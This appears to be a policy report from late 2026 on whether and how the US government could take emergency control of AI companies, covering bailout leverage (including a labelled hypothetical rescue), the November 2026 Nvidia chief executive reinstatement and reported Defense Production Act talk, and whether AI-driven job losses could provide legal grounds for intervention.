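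The government might become a creditor to data centres without planning to. If a bank that had lent heavily to them failed, the FDIC would take over its loans, along with the bank's right to repossess the buildings or renegotiate the terms. The FDIC normally sells such loans quickly, but a president who wanted computing power might press it to keep them.

The government would have to ask Congress for the money to fund a rescue as large as AIG's. In 2008, Congress approved bailout money two weeks after the Treasury's first draft of the bill, and a developer losing billions of dollars a month might not survive that long.

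### How exposed the industry is

The most useful public figures on deals among AI companies come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which published the first chapter of its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026) on 13 October. Two IMF officials, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), summarise a review of 14 such deals since 2023 in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. Investors provided about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for commitments worth $1.4 trillion in future revenue. The equity came mainly from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and went to financially weaker AI companies, according to Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish report on the findings.

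Such deals are called circular because the money tends to come back to the investor. For example, a chipmaker invests in a developer, and the developer spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. If the developer gets into trouble, the chipmaker's stake falls in value and its expected sales disappear. Lenders who relied on those sales also lose money.

The IMF has become more worried over the past year. In October 2025 its chief economist said that equity had financed most of the boom, so a fall in share prices would not necessarily spread to the financial system. In April 2026 the IMF still said that the effect of an AI investment slowdown on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October hyperscalers were issuing a tenth of the world's new investment-grade bonds, whereas in 2024 their share had been below 1 per cent, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking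 yields as looming global market risks*.

In its October report, the IMF tested banks against a hypothetical downturn caused by an AI slowdown and fragile bond markets, and most came through well, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. But banks holding 22 per cent of global banking assets ended the test with weak capital, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. The IMF did not predict a collapse. It said an AI selloff would not necessarily threaten financial stability by itself but could if other weaknesses amplified it.

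Some of those weaknesses have already appeared. The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks* reported that by the spring of 2026 Blackstone, Apollo and several other managers of private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, had limited how much investors could withdraw. In July the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which Leopold Aschenbrenner founded after writing the essays of that name, lost money on AI investments it had made largely with borrowed funds. Its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell assets.

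The clearest warnings of financial trouble came in November. CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to other companies, owes about $50 billion. Late that month, insuring $10 million of its debt against default cost about $1.3 million a year (1,314 basis points), according to the conservative columnist Daniel Horowitz, who cited Reuters. Horowitz also reported that the bank HSBC had sold about $300 million of loans for a data-centre project in New Mexico at roughly 85 cents on the dollar. These prices suggest that lenders doubt particular borrowers, but they don't show that the whole industry is about to fail.

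The largest companies are under less pressure, though they are spending heavily. Alphabet invested $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the $42.3 billion its operations brought in, but it still had $265.1 billion in cash and securities. Nvidia has promised to support many of its customers. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, estimates these commitments at about $400 billion, including a conditional $105 billion guarantee for a data-centre project in Ohio. They would not all fall due together, and he regards Nvidia's market value of about $3.9 trillion as a substantial cushion. But an AI crash would reduce that value just as customers began to call on the guarantees.

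The companies most likely to need a rescue are therefore loss-making AI developers and indebted data-centre owners. Hyperscalers would be more likely to buy or lend to these companies, so a government might have to compete with hyperscalers to set the terms of a developer's rescue.

### An invented rescue

The following example shows how loan terms could give a government control. The company and all of its figures are invented.

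Example AI is a hypothetical company that has $6 billion in cash and loses $3 billion a month. It owes lenders $40 billion. If it went bankrupt and sold everything, it would raise $25 billion, so its lenders would get 62.5 cents on the dollar and its shareholders would get nothing. No private investor will lend to it before its cash runs out in two months. In this scenario, Congress has passed an emergency law that funds rescues and lets the Treasury set conditions on them.

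The Treasury offers $30 billion, paying $10 billion at once and $5 billion at the end of each of the next four quarters. Example AI cuts its losses to $2 billion a month. With the first payment it has $16 billion, which would last eight months. If the Treasury withheld the later payments, the company would be back in danger before the year was out. That gives officials a way to enforce these terms:

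| Term | What the agreement requires | How the company could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Warrants for 79.9 per cent of the shares at almost no cost | Buy the warrants or shares back |
| Board seats | The Treasury picks four of nine directors, and the company needs their consent to sell itself or move its model weights | Repay the loan |
| Audit rights | Government inspectors can read training logs and safety test results | Repay the loan |
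| Training limit | No training run above 10^27 operations without the Treasury's consent | Repay the loan |

The training limit would restrain the company most, and the audit rights would let officials check that the company was respecting it. The ownership term looks the most drastic, but it would not by itself stop a training run, and the four directors could not outvote the other five on ordinary business.

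If Example AI broke the training limit, it would be in breach of contract. The Treasury could stop its payments and demand its money back, but nobody would face prison, whereas executives who defied a DPA order could. The limit would disappear if a hyperscaler lent Example AI enough to repay the Treasury. To make the limit last, officials could attach it to a special share with veto rights. The government obtained such a "golden share" in U.S. Steel in 2025, as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy it.

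The limit on training would also reduce the value of the Treasury's own shares. Suppose Example AI's shares would be worth $100 billion in two years if it could train freely, but only $60 billion under the limit. The government's stake would be worth $79.9 billion without the limit and $47.9 billion with it, so the limit would cost taxpayers about $32 billion. A finance ministry that hopes to get its money back will be tempted to relax the limit. A rescue is therefore better suited to mobilising control than to restraining control, because a more capable model helps the armed forces and also raises the value of the government's shares.

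Two legal problems remain. The existing lenders would have to agree to rank behind the Treasury, or the company would have to enter bankruptcy, where a judge can sometimes put the Treasury first without their consent. The Constitution also limits what the government can demand in return for money. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make American groups adopt an official policy against prostitution as a condition of funds for fighting AIDS. A term that required Example AI's model to express the government's opinions would invite the same objection, but a limit on the size of training runs probably would not.

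### Plans for after a crash

Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group on economic regulation, argues in *After the AI Crash* (2026) that Congress should prepare its response before a crash, because legislators in a hurry drop reforms that take time to work out. He describes two possible crashes. In the milder one, most of the damage stays within the technology industry, as it did after the dot-com boom of the 1990s. In the other, losses spread through lenders, pension funds and insurers to the whole economy, as they did in 2008.

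He opposes bailing out AI companies or the financial firms that backed them. If the government gives them relief anyway, he wants the public to get something of similar value in return, such as shares. His larger idea is to create a public cloud from data centres that companies can no longer afford to run, and to continue, for public purposes, AI research that private companies may stop funding. He would also restrict circular investments and opaque debt, and create a new regulator for AI and digital markets.

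Unlike a rescue loan, a public cloud would give officials compute to allocate without having to direct any private company. They could refuse to rent it for dangerous training runs, but they could not stop a developer that had chips elsewhere. The government would also have to buy the data centers quickly, because AI chips lose value much faster than the buildings that house them. If Congress debated the plan for three years, the equipment might be outdated by the time the government bought it. Some of the cheapest sites would be half-built, with no power supply.

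Ramzanali also proposes a "Glass-Steagall for AI" that would separate data centres from the algorithms that run on them, much as the 1933 law separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Google, which has both, would presumably have to split. This could help a government restrain AI, because a data-centre owner with no model of its own would have less reason to hide what its customers were training. But officials who wanted to mobilise AI quickly would have to deal with more companies, which could hinder them.

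His evidence for a coming crash is partly out of date. He contrasts trillions of dollars of planned investment with 2025 revenues of $13 billion at OpenAI and $4 billion at Anthropic. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. Spending has also grown, so the industry may still not earn enough to justify it, but the gap between investment and revenue is no longer as extreme as in his figures.

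The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, focuses on refusing rescues. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* warns that the AI boom increasingly looks like a speculative bubble and urges policymakers to prepare now to resist the companies' demands for public money. Preparing early matters because a promise not to rescue anyone is hard to keep during a panic. Lenders also lend more freely when they expect a rescue, which makes the eventual crash worse.

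Horowitz reaches a similar conclusion from the political right. He fears that Washington will declare a company indispensable, protect the people who run it and then claim that it cannot be allowed to fail. He wants lenders and investors to absorb the losses.

Opponents of bailouts would give up the leverage that comes with a rescue, such as the chance to make a limit on training a condition of the loan. Ramzanali answers that Congress can restrain the industry by passing laws that apply to every company, including those that never needed help. That is the better method if Congress acts. The choice is harder if Congress is deadlocked and a failing company is about to auction a dangerous model. Even then, the government might do better to buy only the model's weights and let the lenders take their losses.

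### How a crash could weaken the case for control

A crash could restrain AI development somewhat without any government order. Companies short of money would cancel training runs, and fewer frontier developers might survive. Officials would then have less reason to take drastic action against those that remained. Many voters would also conclude that the industry had exaggerated what AI could do, which would make it harder for a president to persuade them that it threatened national survival.

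Governments would also have less money for mobilising control. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that high public debt, inflation and rising borrowing costs leave policymakers much less room to support their economies than in past crises. A government struggling to sell its own bonds might let a developer fail even if its defence ministry wanted to save it.

But whether a government would need control, and could exercise it, depends on why investors lost confidence. The IMF sees "growing evidence" both that the economic gains from AI may be smaller than expected and that AI may need less investment than companies have planned. If the gains were disappointing, the danger from AI might be smaller too. If capable models had instead become cheaper to build, share prices could collapse while the technology kept improving. Bankrupt companies would sell their chips at a discount, perhaps to buyers that officials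 knew little about, and unemployed researchers would look for work elsewhere. The government would then have more reason to want control, but less ability to exercise it through the few company boards and very large data centers it could use today.

A company may also neglect safety as it runs out of money. Ramzanali expects struggling firms to cut research spending and lay off staff, and security and safety teams bring in little revenue. A developer with two months of cash left might release a model early because it needed the sales. The best justification for intervening would be the risk from the company's model, and an official could make that case without claiming that the economy needed the company.

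## What did the Nvidia crisis of November 2026 show?

In November 2026 the Trump administration decided that the economy needed Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and that Nvidia needed the chief executive who had resigned less than two weeks earlier. It pressed the company to take him back, and the board did so without the government spending any money or issuing an order.

### From the sell-off to the reinstatement

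Nvidia's shares had been falling for weeks. On 5 November they lost 9.26 per cent, or about $448 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record* (2026). Investors doubted that spending on data centres would pay off, and Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, which made closer scrutiny of data centres more likely.

A scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then made the crisis worse. He admitted to an affair amid reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, whom US intelligence officials suspect of working for China. She was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities are investigating over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. China denies the spying allegation, Megaspeed says it operates lawfully, and the US attorney general said in November that the Justice Department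 had reached no conclusion about her.

News outlets usually date Huang's resignation to 12 November, when Nvidia announced it, but the board had accepted it the day before, according to a company filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). Outlets also give different figures for Nvidia's loss in market value because they measured different periods. TechCrunch's figure of $855 billion measures the fall to a low point during trading on 12 November. Over the full week Nvidia lost about $573 billion, the largest weekly loss on record for any listed company, according to Dow Jones data in Al Bayan's *«إنفيديا» تخسر 600 مليار دولار في أسبوع* (2026) ("Nvidia loses 600 billion dollars in a week").

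On 17 November Huang said he would be honoured to return, but the board said it did not plan to reinstate him. The next day the Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, was investigating whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors. According to Mint's *SEC is probing Nvidia amid departure of CEO Jensen Huang*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether the company had pushed illicit sales to China to raise its earnings, and wanted answers from the board within ten days.

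Nvidia's shares closed down 14 per cent on Friday 20 November. Gupta's *Nvidia stock crash* reported that the S&P 500 fell 3.7 per cent that day, leaving it more than 10 per cent below its October high, and that Anthropic, which had listed its shares that week, fell 8.5 per cent. Trump told reporters he would love to see Huang get a second chance. Khaleej Times' *US investigates Nvidia accounting practices amid deepening turmoil* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, ruled that out.

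Over the weekend Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to help resolve the matter. The Jerusalem Post, citing the New York Times, reports in *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* that Vance spoke privately with Huang and helped get the directors an assurance that the administration did not consider him a security threat. On Monday 23 November Nvidia announced that the board had voted unanimously to reinstate him. Nvidia said in its statement that the directors had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and were confident, based on that input, that his return posed no national security risk. An investigation by independent directors continues.

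"The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump told CNBC. Reports differ on whether he acknowledged calling into the board meeting. The Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO just days after rejecting his* (2026) says he declined to say, while Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* states that he confirmed that he had.

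| Date | Share price at close | Market value | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | $239.24 | $5.78 trillion | Record high |
| 5 November | $181.60 | $4.39 trillion | AI shares fall sharply |
| 13 November | about $162 | $3.92 trillion | End of the week in which Huang resigned |
| 20 November | about $126 | about $3.0 trillion | Last trading day before the White House's weekend effort |
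| 23 November | $165.05 | about $4.0 trillion | Reinstatement |
| 25 November | about $147 | about $3.6 trillion | Two days of further falls |

The approximate figures are calculated from reported percentage changes and a share count of about 24.2 billion. The last row uses falls of 5.9 and 5 per cent from RMF24's *Prawo z czasów zimnej wojny* ("A law from the Cold War era"). By Wednesday, Nvidia had lost nearly half of Monday's gain.

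### The reported discussions about the DPA

On 25 November the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to push the board into reinstating Huang. The Post cited three unnamed people familiar with the discussions, according to the summary in Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act to bring Jensen*. They said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, took part. Two of the three sources also named Emil Michael, who had vowed in October to use export controls against uncooperative AI companies.

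The act does not let anyone choose a company's chief executive. But one of the three, an administration official, said the government could use it to make Nvidia shift more production to military projects, which could have cut the company's profits. The board would then have had a reason to rehire Huang in order to avoid the orders.

A Pentagon official replied that the conversations "never happened" and that none of the department's leaders had made such a proposal. This official also declined to be named, so neither account has a named source. The Post could not establish what, if anything, officials told Nvidia, or whether the Pentagon's arguments reached Trump and Vance. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the directors did not view the discussions as a threat. The DPA may therefore have had no effect on the outcome even if the Post's report is accurate.

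Bill Greenwalt, who studies the act at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Post that the law's text does not support using it to tie Nvidia up in government contracts. Priority orders are meant for goods the government needs. If officials ordered chips only to influence a board's vote, the company could argue in court that the order did not serve national defence. Judges usually defer to the Pentagon about what it needs, and it could surely have found a use for more chips. But evidence that officials placed the order to influence the vote would have damaged their case.

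The threat would also have been hard to believe. The administration wanted Huang back partly to steady the markets, and diverting Nvidia's chips from its most profitable customers would probably have pushed the company's shares down further.

Greenwalt thought export controls would have been more effective. The government already decides which chips Nvidia may sell abroad, and courts have little power to review those decisions.

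Pete Harrell, a lawyer and visiting scholar at Georgetown University, also could not see how the act would put Huang back in his job. He was more concerned about how the administration treats private companies. He thought it had little interest in writing regulations and preferred "getting five companies in a room and kind of telling them what to do".

Some technology investors liked the idea. Before the reinstatement, the cryptocurrency investor Balaji Srinivasan suggested that the Pentagon might intervene on Huang's side, because a series of likely cyberattacks had made his return a matter of national security. People in the industry who would object to a DPA order halting their training runs may welcome one that protects their investments.

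### Government stakes, and the idea of one in Nvidia

The day after the reinstatement, Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). A week later Semafor reported that he had raised the idea privately but not with the company, and The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* (2026) noted that nobody had explained how such a deal would work.

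The government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In February, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research group, estimated that the government had committed about $10 billion, most of it to Intel. Cato's Tad DeHaven calls the stakes an improvised portfolio that the administration has built without legislation. By contrast, Congress authorised the bank stakes that the government bought in 2008.

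The Intel deal shows why the legal basis is in doubt. The government put $8.9 billion into Intel, including $5.7 billion from the CHIPS Act of 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's NVIDIA Stake Idea Puts His Estimated $6M-$71M Stock Holdings in Focus* (2026). The act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees, but does not expressly mention taking shares in return. The administration can reply that the act also lets the commerce secretary enter into "other transactions" on terms he considers appropriate, and that Intel agreed. A company that has agreed to a deal has little reason to challenge it, and outsiders would struggle to show that the deal had harmed them.

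However, a company may consent under pressure. Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign only days before announcing the deal. Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal* reported that James McRitchie, an Intel shareholder, said it would set a bad precedent if a president could take a tenth of a company by threatening its chief executive.

Nvidia has received no comparable grants that the government could exchange for shares. At the closing price on 23 November, a tenth of the company would have cost about $400 billion, forty times what the government had committed to all its stakes by February. Congress would almost certainly have to provide that money.

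Nvidia might instead hand over shares in return for something it wanted, such as export licences. The government already has a similar arrangement. Since January 2026, it has allowed some AI chip sales to China only if it receives part of the proceeds. But on 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed H200 chips to China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026), so new licences for those chips might be worth little to it.

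In August 2025 Bessent had said the government was not considering a stake in Nvidia because the company did not need financial support. Nvidia still did not need any in November 2026, so a stake now would have to serve some other purpose, such as profit for taxpayers or influence over the company.

### Was it a bailout?

Nidhi Hegde of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, said the intervention is what happens when a company becomes "too big to fail". Trump partly supported her view when he told CNBC that the stock market's fall had "probably" influenced him. The Post's sources said Trump and Vance saw Huang as uniquely able to calm investors.

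But Nvidia was not failing. Its quarterly revenue had just risen 103 per cent from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, according to *Why US SEC is probing Nvidia disclosures amid turmoil after Huang's exit* (Raj, 2026). AIG and General Motors had needed cash in 2008, whereas Nvidia's directors needed assurance that rehiring Huang would not put them in conflict with the government. Only the government could give that assurance, and it did so while several investigations were unfinished.

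The Wall Street Journal's editorial board suggested that the assurance went further. According to The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*, it wrote that Trump appeared to have promised not to punish Nvidia for possible export-control or securities violations if the company rehired Huang. This inference comes from an opinion article and is not an established fact. If it were true, taxpayers would still have paid nothing, but the government would have given up some of its ability to enforce the law.

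Trump may also have had a personal financial interest. The Washington Post estimated from his financial disclosures that he held $6 million to $71 million of Nvidia shares in September. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments, and the disclosures do not show whether he directed any of the trades.

### Was it ordinary pressure or a rehearsal?

Presidents have pressed companies in similar ways before. In April 1962 President Kennedy denounced steel companies for raising prices. His administration opened antitrust inquiries and moved defence orders to companies that had not raised prices, and the others gave way within three days. The methods of November 2026 were much the same: public appeals, private calls and, if the Post is right, talk of using military orders to apply pressure. Trump's goal was more unusual than Kennedy's aim of cheaper steel, because he wanted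 to decide who ran a profitable company.

The reinstatement also had some features of emergency control. Officials sought a specific decision from an AI company and justified it by the danger to markets and national security. But they gained no continuing say over which chips Nvidia makes or who receives them, and there is no public evidence that they were practising for a larger intervention. The Post's account suggests that they improvised, choosing the result they wanted and then looking for a law that might help them get it. That approach would be much harder to challenge in a war, when real military needs could justify the same orders.

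Political pressure is the best description of the three, provided that nobody takes it to mean that the case was routine.

The administration used its influence to protect the industry. It could reasonably have ordered an emergency audit or temporarily halted some exports, because a suspected foreign spy was close to the head of the main AI chip company and there was suspected smuggling of its products. On the day of the reinstatement, the Commerce Department did put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist that makes American export licences hard to get, but the government supported Nvidia. Sources told Reuters that Trump and Vance had become convinced that Huang was the only person protecting open-weight models, which anyone can download, and this belief favoured keeping AI widely available.

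### Pressure in place of a legal power

Persuasion had clear advantages for officials over an order. It took a weekend and required none of the findings needed under a statute such as the Defense Production Act. It also left a court very little to review, because the board voted for the result and said it served the shareholders. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing speech they dislike, but that rule would do little to help a board under pressure over its choice of chief executive.

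The public loses some oversight when officials use private calls instead of formal orders. Officials who issue a formal order have to name the legal power they are using, and the company can challenge it in court. After a private call, Congress may have to question the people involved to learn what officials said. Three House committees were due to question Huang in early December. Elizabeth Warren, who is about to chair the Senate Banking Committee, called the reinstatement "reckless" and said Nvidia's executives and board still owed Congress answers.

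Persuasion also depends on what the company wants, and Nvidia's directors had their own reasons to change their minds. The shares had fallen by almost half since October, many employees and investors had signed a petition for Huang's return, and he was eager to come back. The board had refused to take him back only days earlier, so the White House probably made a difference, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

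Anthropic resisted much harsher pressure in February, but the Pentagon was asking it to give up limits it considered important, while the White House was asking Nvidia to rehire its founder. A demand that a frontier developer stop training its next model would be closer to the Pentagon's demand, so a friendly call from the vice president would be less likely to succeed. Nvidia's board gave way before the administration had to decide what to do about a second refusal.

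## Could mass job losses justify emergency action on AI?

The White House intervened at Nvidia after a fall in share prices, which anyone could follow minute by minute. Job losses from automation would happen more slowly and be harder to interpret. As of early December 2026, US figures show no mass job loss from any cause, although employment of young people has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI.

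### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They ranked occupations by how easily a language model could do their tasks, divided them into fifths, and measured how employment changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

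Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore employ 19 per cent fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with the rest. That shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

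The 19 per cent gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from layoffs. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2 per cent. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues give reasons to suspect that AI caused the gap, though they do not claim that it did. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them with the work.

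The main reason for doubt is education. Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but the difference shrinks to about 9 points once the economists adjust for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, it is about 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap is also wider in ADP's records than in national surveys.

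*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds a similar pattern in government records. Employment of early-career workers fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state. Hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, which casts some doubt on AI as the cause, because few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot so quickly. The Harvard economist David Deming thinks the decline in junior hiring began about six months before the release, and suspects remote work, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

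### Graduates and the national figures

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for an effect of AI on the employment of 2026 graduates. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years.

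Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young workers without a degree. The rate was 7.3 per cent, higher than a year earlier but within the normal range, according to the Greek news site Reporter. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. This added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but the wider measure showed no significant increase in 2026 either.

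Both studies could be right. If a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer takes a job in a shop, employment in an exposed occupation falls but unemployment does not rise. The household survey is also small, so it could miss a modest effect on one age group. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* gives a further reason for caution. Unemployment has risen over three years among young workers both with and without degrees, and those without degrees are much less likely to work in exposed occupations.

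US unemployment fell to 4 per cent in November 2026, the lowest rate since January 2025. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The largest losses were in hotels, restaurants and bars, which would not be the first businesses expected to automate jobs with language models. Meanwhile, investment in AI was creating jobs in factories and construction. However, Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics expected companies' use of AI, along with higher interest rates, to slow hiring in the first half of 2027.

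A low unemployment rate can hide people who have given up looking for work, and the labour force did shrink by 178,000 in November. But the number of people outside it who said they wanted a job fell by 547,000, to 5.5 million, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. That does not look like a large hidden group of workers displaced by AI. The official figures do not show why people left the labour force or identify AI as the cause of any job losses.

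### Unemployment as a legal ground

No current federal statute appears to let the government control companies because of unemployment alone. A president could declare unemployment a national emergency, but the strongest powers this would make available concern national defence or foreign threats.

Several laws mention unemployment or layoffs, but they do not let officials direct an AI company. The Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978 makes full employment a national goal and directs the government to rely mainly on private enterprise to reach it. A 1988 law requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but it does not let anyone forbid the layoff. Under the Trade Act of 1974, the president can restrict imports that seriously injure an American industry, and unemployment counts as evidence of injury. That power covers only imports,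 so it would not apply to an AI model trained and run in Texas.

Officials would also struggle to prove why jobs were lost. Employers know best why they cut a job, but they may have reasons to mislead. A company may tell investors that AI has made it more efficient when it had actually hired too many people, or blame a weak economy after automating a department. Since 2025, New York has asked employers that file layoff notices whether automation was a reason, but the state has to rely on their answers.

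Congress once gave a president power over industry because of unemployment. The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 declared "a national emergency productive of widespread unemployment and disorganization of industry". It let President Franklin Roosevelt approve "codes of fair competition" and made violating them a crime. Trade groups drafted the codes, which set wages, hours and business practices across whole industries.

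### Why one Depression measure survived and another fell

The codes reached the Supreme Court in *Schechter Poultry v. United States* (1935). Prosecutors had won convictions against the owners of a Brooklyn poultry slaughterhouse for breaking their trade's code, including its rules on wages and hours and a ban on letting customers pick out individual chickens. The justices unanimously threw out the convictions, and Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that extraordinary conditions "do not create or enlarge constitutional power". The Court held that Congress had given the president its lawmaking power with almost no standards to guide him. It also held that the slaughterhouse's local sales and its workers' pay lay beyond federal power over interstate commerce.

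Hughes had upheld a different Depression measure 16 months earlier, in *Home Building and Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934). A Minnesota law let courts give homeowners more time to buy back their homes after a foreclosure. The Blaisdells, a Minneapolis couple, got until May 1935 if they paid $40 a month towards taxes, insurance, interest and the debt. The lender argued that this violated the Constitution's ban on state laws that impair contracts. The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Hughes wrote that an emergency does not create power but may "furnish the occasion" for using power that already exists.

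The two rulings are consistent. Minnesota's legislature already had broad authority to protect the public, and it wrote the relief itself. The law dealt with one problem, judges set reasonable terms in each case, lenders received some payment while they waited, and the extensions had an end date. A time limit alone would not have been enough. The Recovery Act, which authorized the industrial codes, was due to expire within three weeks, but the Court still ruled against it because of who made the rules and how far they reached.

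*Schechter*'s narrow reading of federal power over commerce is out of date. The Court has read that power much more broadly since 1937, and Congress could clearly regulate AI services sold across the country. The ruling's limit on handing over legislative power is also weaker than it looks. The Court has not struck down a federal statute on that ground since 1935, and in 2025 it rejected such a challenge to a telephone and internet subsidy programme by six votes to three.

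Even so, the two cases are a useful guide to drafting. A state law that paused certain AI-related dismissals for a year and let judges grant exemptions would resemble Minnesota's moratorium. A federal law directing the president to issue whatever rules for AI companies he thought would protect employment would resemble the industrial codes. A president who acted without either kind of law would be in a weaker legal position than Roosevelt, who had authority from an act of Congress.

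### Sudden and gradual losses

US unemployment rose from 3.5 per cent in February 2020 to 14.8 per cent in April, after the COVID-19 pandemic closed much of the economy. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, and 14 days later Congress passed the CARES Act, which spent about $2.2 trillion on payments to households, extra unemployment benefits and support for businesses. Senate leaders had published their first version of the bill eight days before it passed.

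Congress passed the CARES Act without waiting for the April unemployment rate, which the government published on 8 May 2020, six weeks after the act became law. The cause of the job losses was also clear without a study, since governors had ordered many businesses to close.

The CARES Act restricted companies mainly through conditions on its aid. For example, airlines that accepted help with wages could not lay off workers against their will until the end of September. When that condition expired, American and United together furloughed about 32,000 people. A government could offer similar terms to employers that were automating quickly, but the companies that profit most from automation would need the money least.

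Gradual automation would not give Congress a deadline to act. Legislators who wanted to wait could say they needed to see next month's figures, or cite economists who attributed the job losses to something else. Congress could do nothing for years and then pass a hurried law after an unrelated shock.

### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), the most widely discussed account of how AI layoffs could turn into a general crisis. It calls itself "a scenario, not a prediction" and takes the form of a memo from June 2028, when unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and share prices have fallen by 38 per cent. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the story had helped cause a dip in the real stock market that week.

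In the first stage, companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them replace more workers. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the result as a deflationary spiral. The main objection is that AI may not replace workers this quickly. In *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a rebuttal from the trading firm Citadel Securities, Flight (2026) points out that job postings for software engineers had risen by 11 per cent in a year. In a follow-up, *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the compute a task needs grows with the square of its complexity, so a task twice as complex needs four times as much. If so, shortages of chips and electricity could leave human workers cheaper for the harder jobs.

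Next, the displaced professionals take gig work, and the extra competition pushes down pay throughout the economy. Retraining for new occupations does not help them, because AI keeps improving at those tasks too, as Fortune (2026) explains. Past technologies eventually created new work, but that is less reassuring if AI can learn the new work too. For now, the payroll data are better evidence. Young people's employment has grown in occupations less exposed to AI, and the Stanford economists find that the adjustment has mostly affected employment, with little sign of it in base pay.

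In the third stage, lost wages reduce consumer spending. Output keeps rising, but the gains go to the owners of computing power. Citrini calls this "Ghost GDP", according to The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026). This is the weakest part of the argument, because money that a company saves on wages stays in the economy as lower prices, profits, or payments to the people who build chips and power stations. Wealthy owners do save more of their income than workers, so total spending could still fall for a while. But for the scenario to happen, the Federal Reserve and Congress would also have to fail to make up the difference for two years. In December 2026 the Federal Reserve faced the opposite problem, inflation, and economists expected it to raise interest rates.

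Finally, borrowers begin to default. In the $13 trillion mortgage market, professionals with excellent credit records can no longer make their payments. Software companies owned by private equity funds also default on their loans, because their customers now use AI to write their own software. Widespread mortgage defaults would require many homeowners to lose income for a long time and be unable to sell their homes for more than they owe. The software defaults are easier to believe, since they could happen without mass unemployment.

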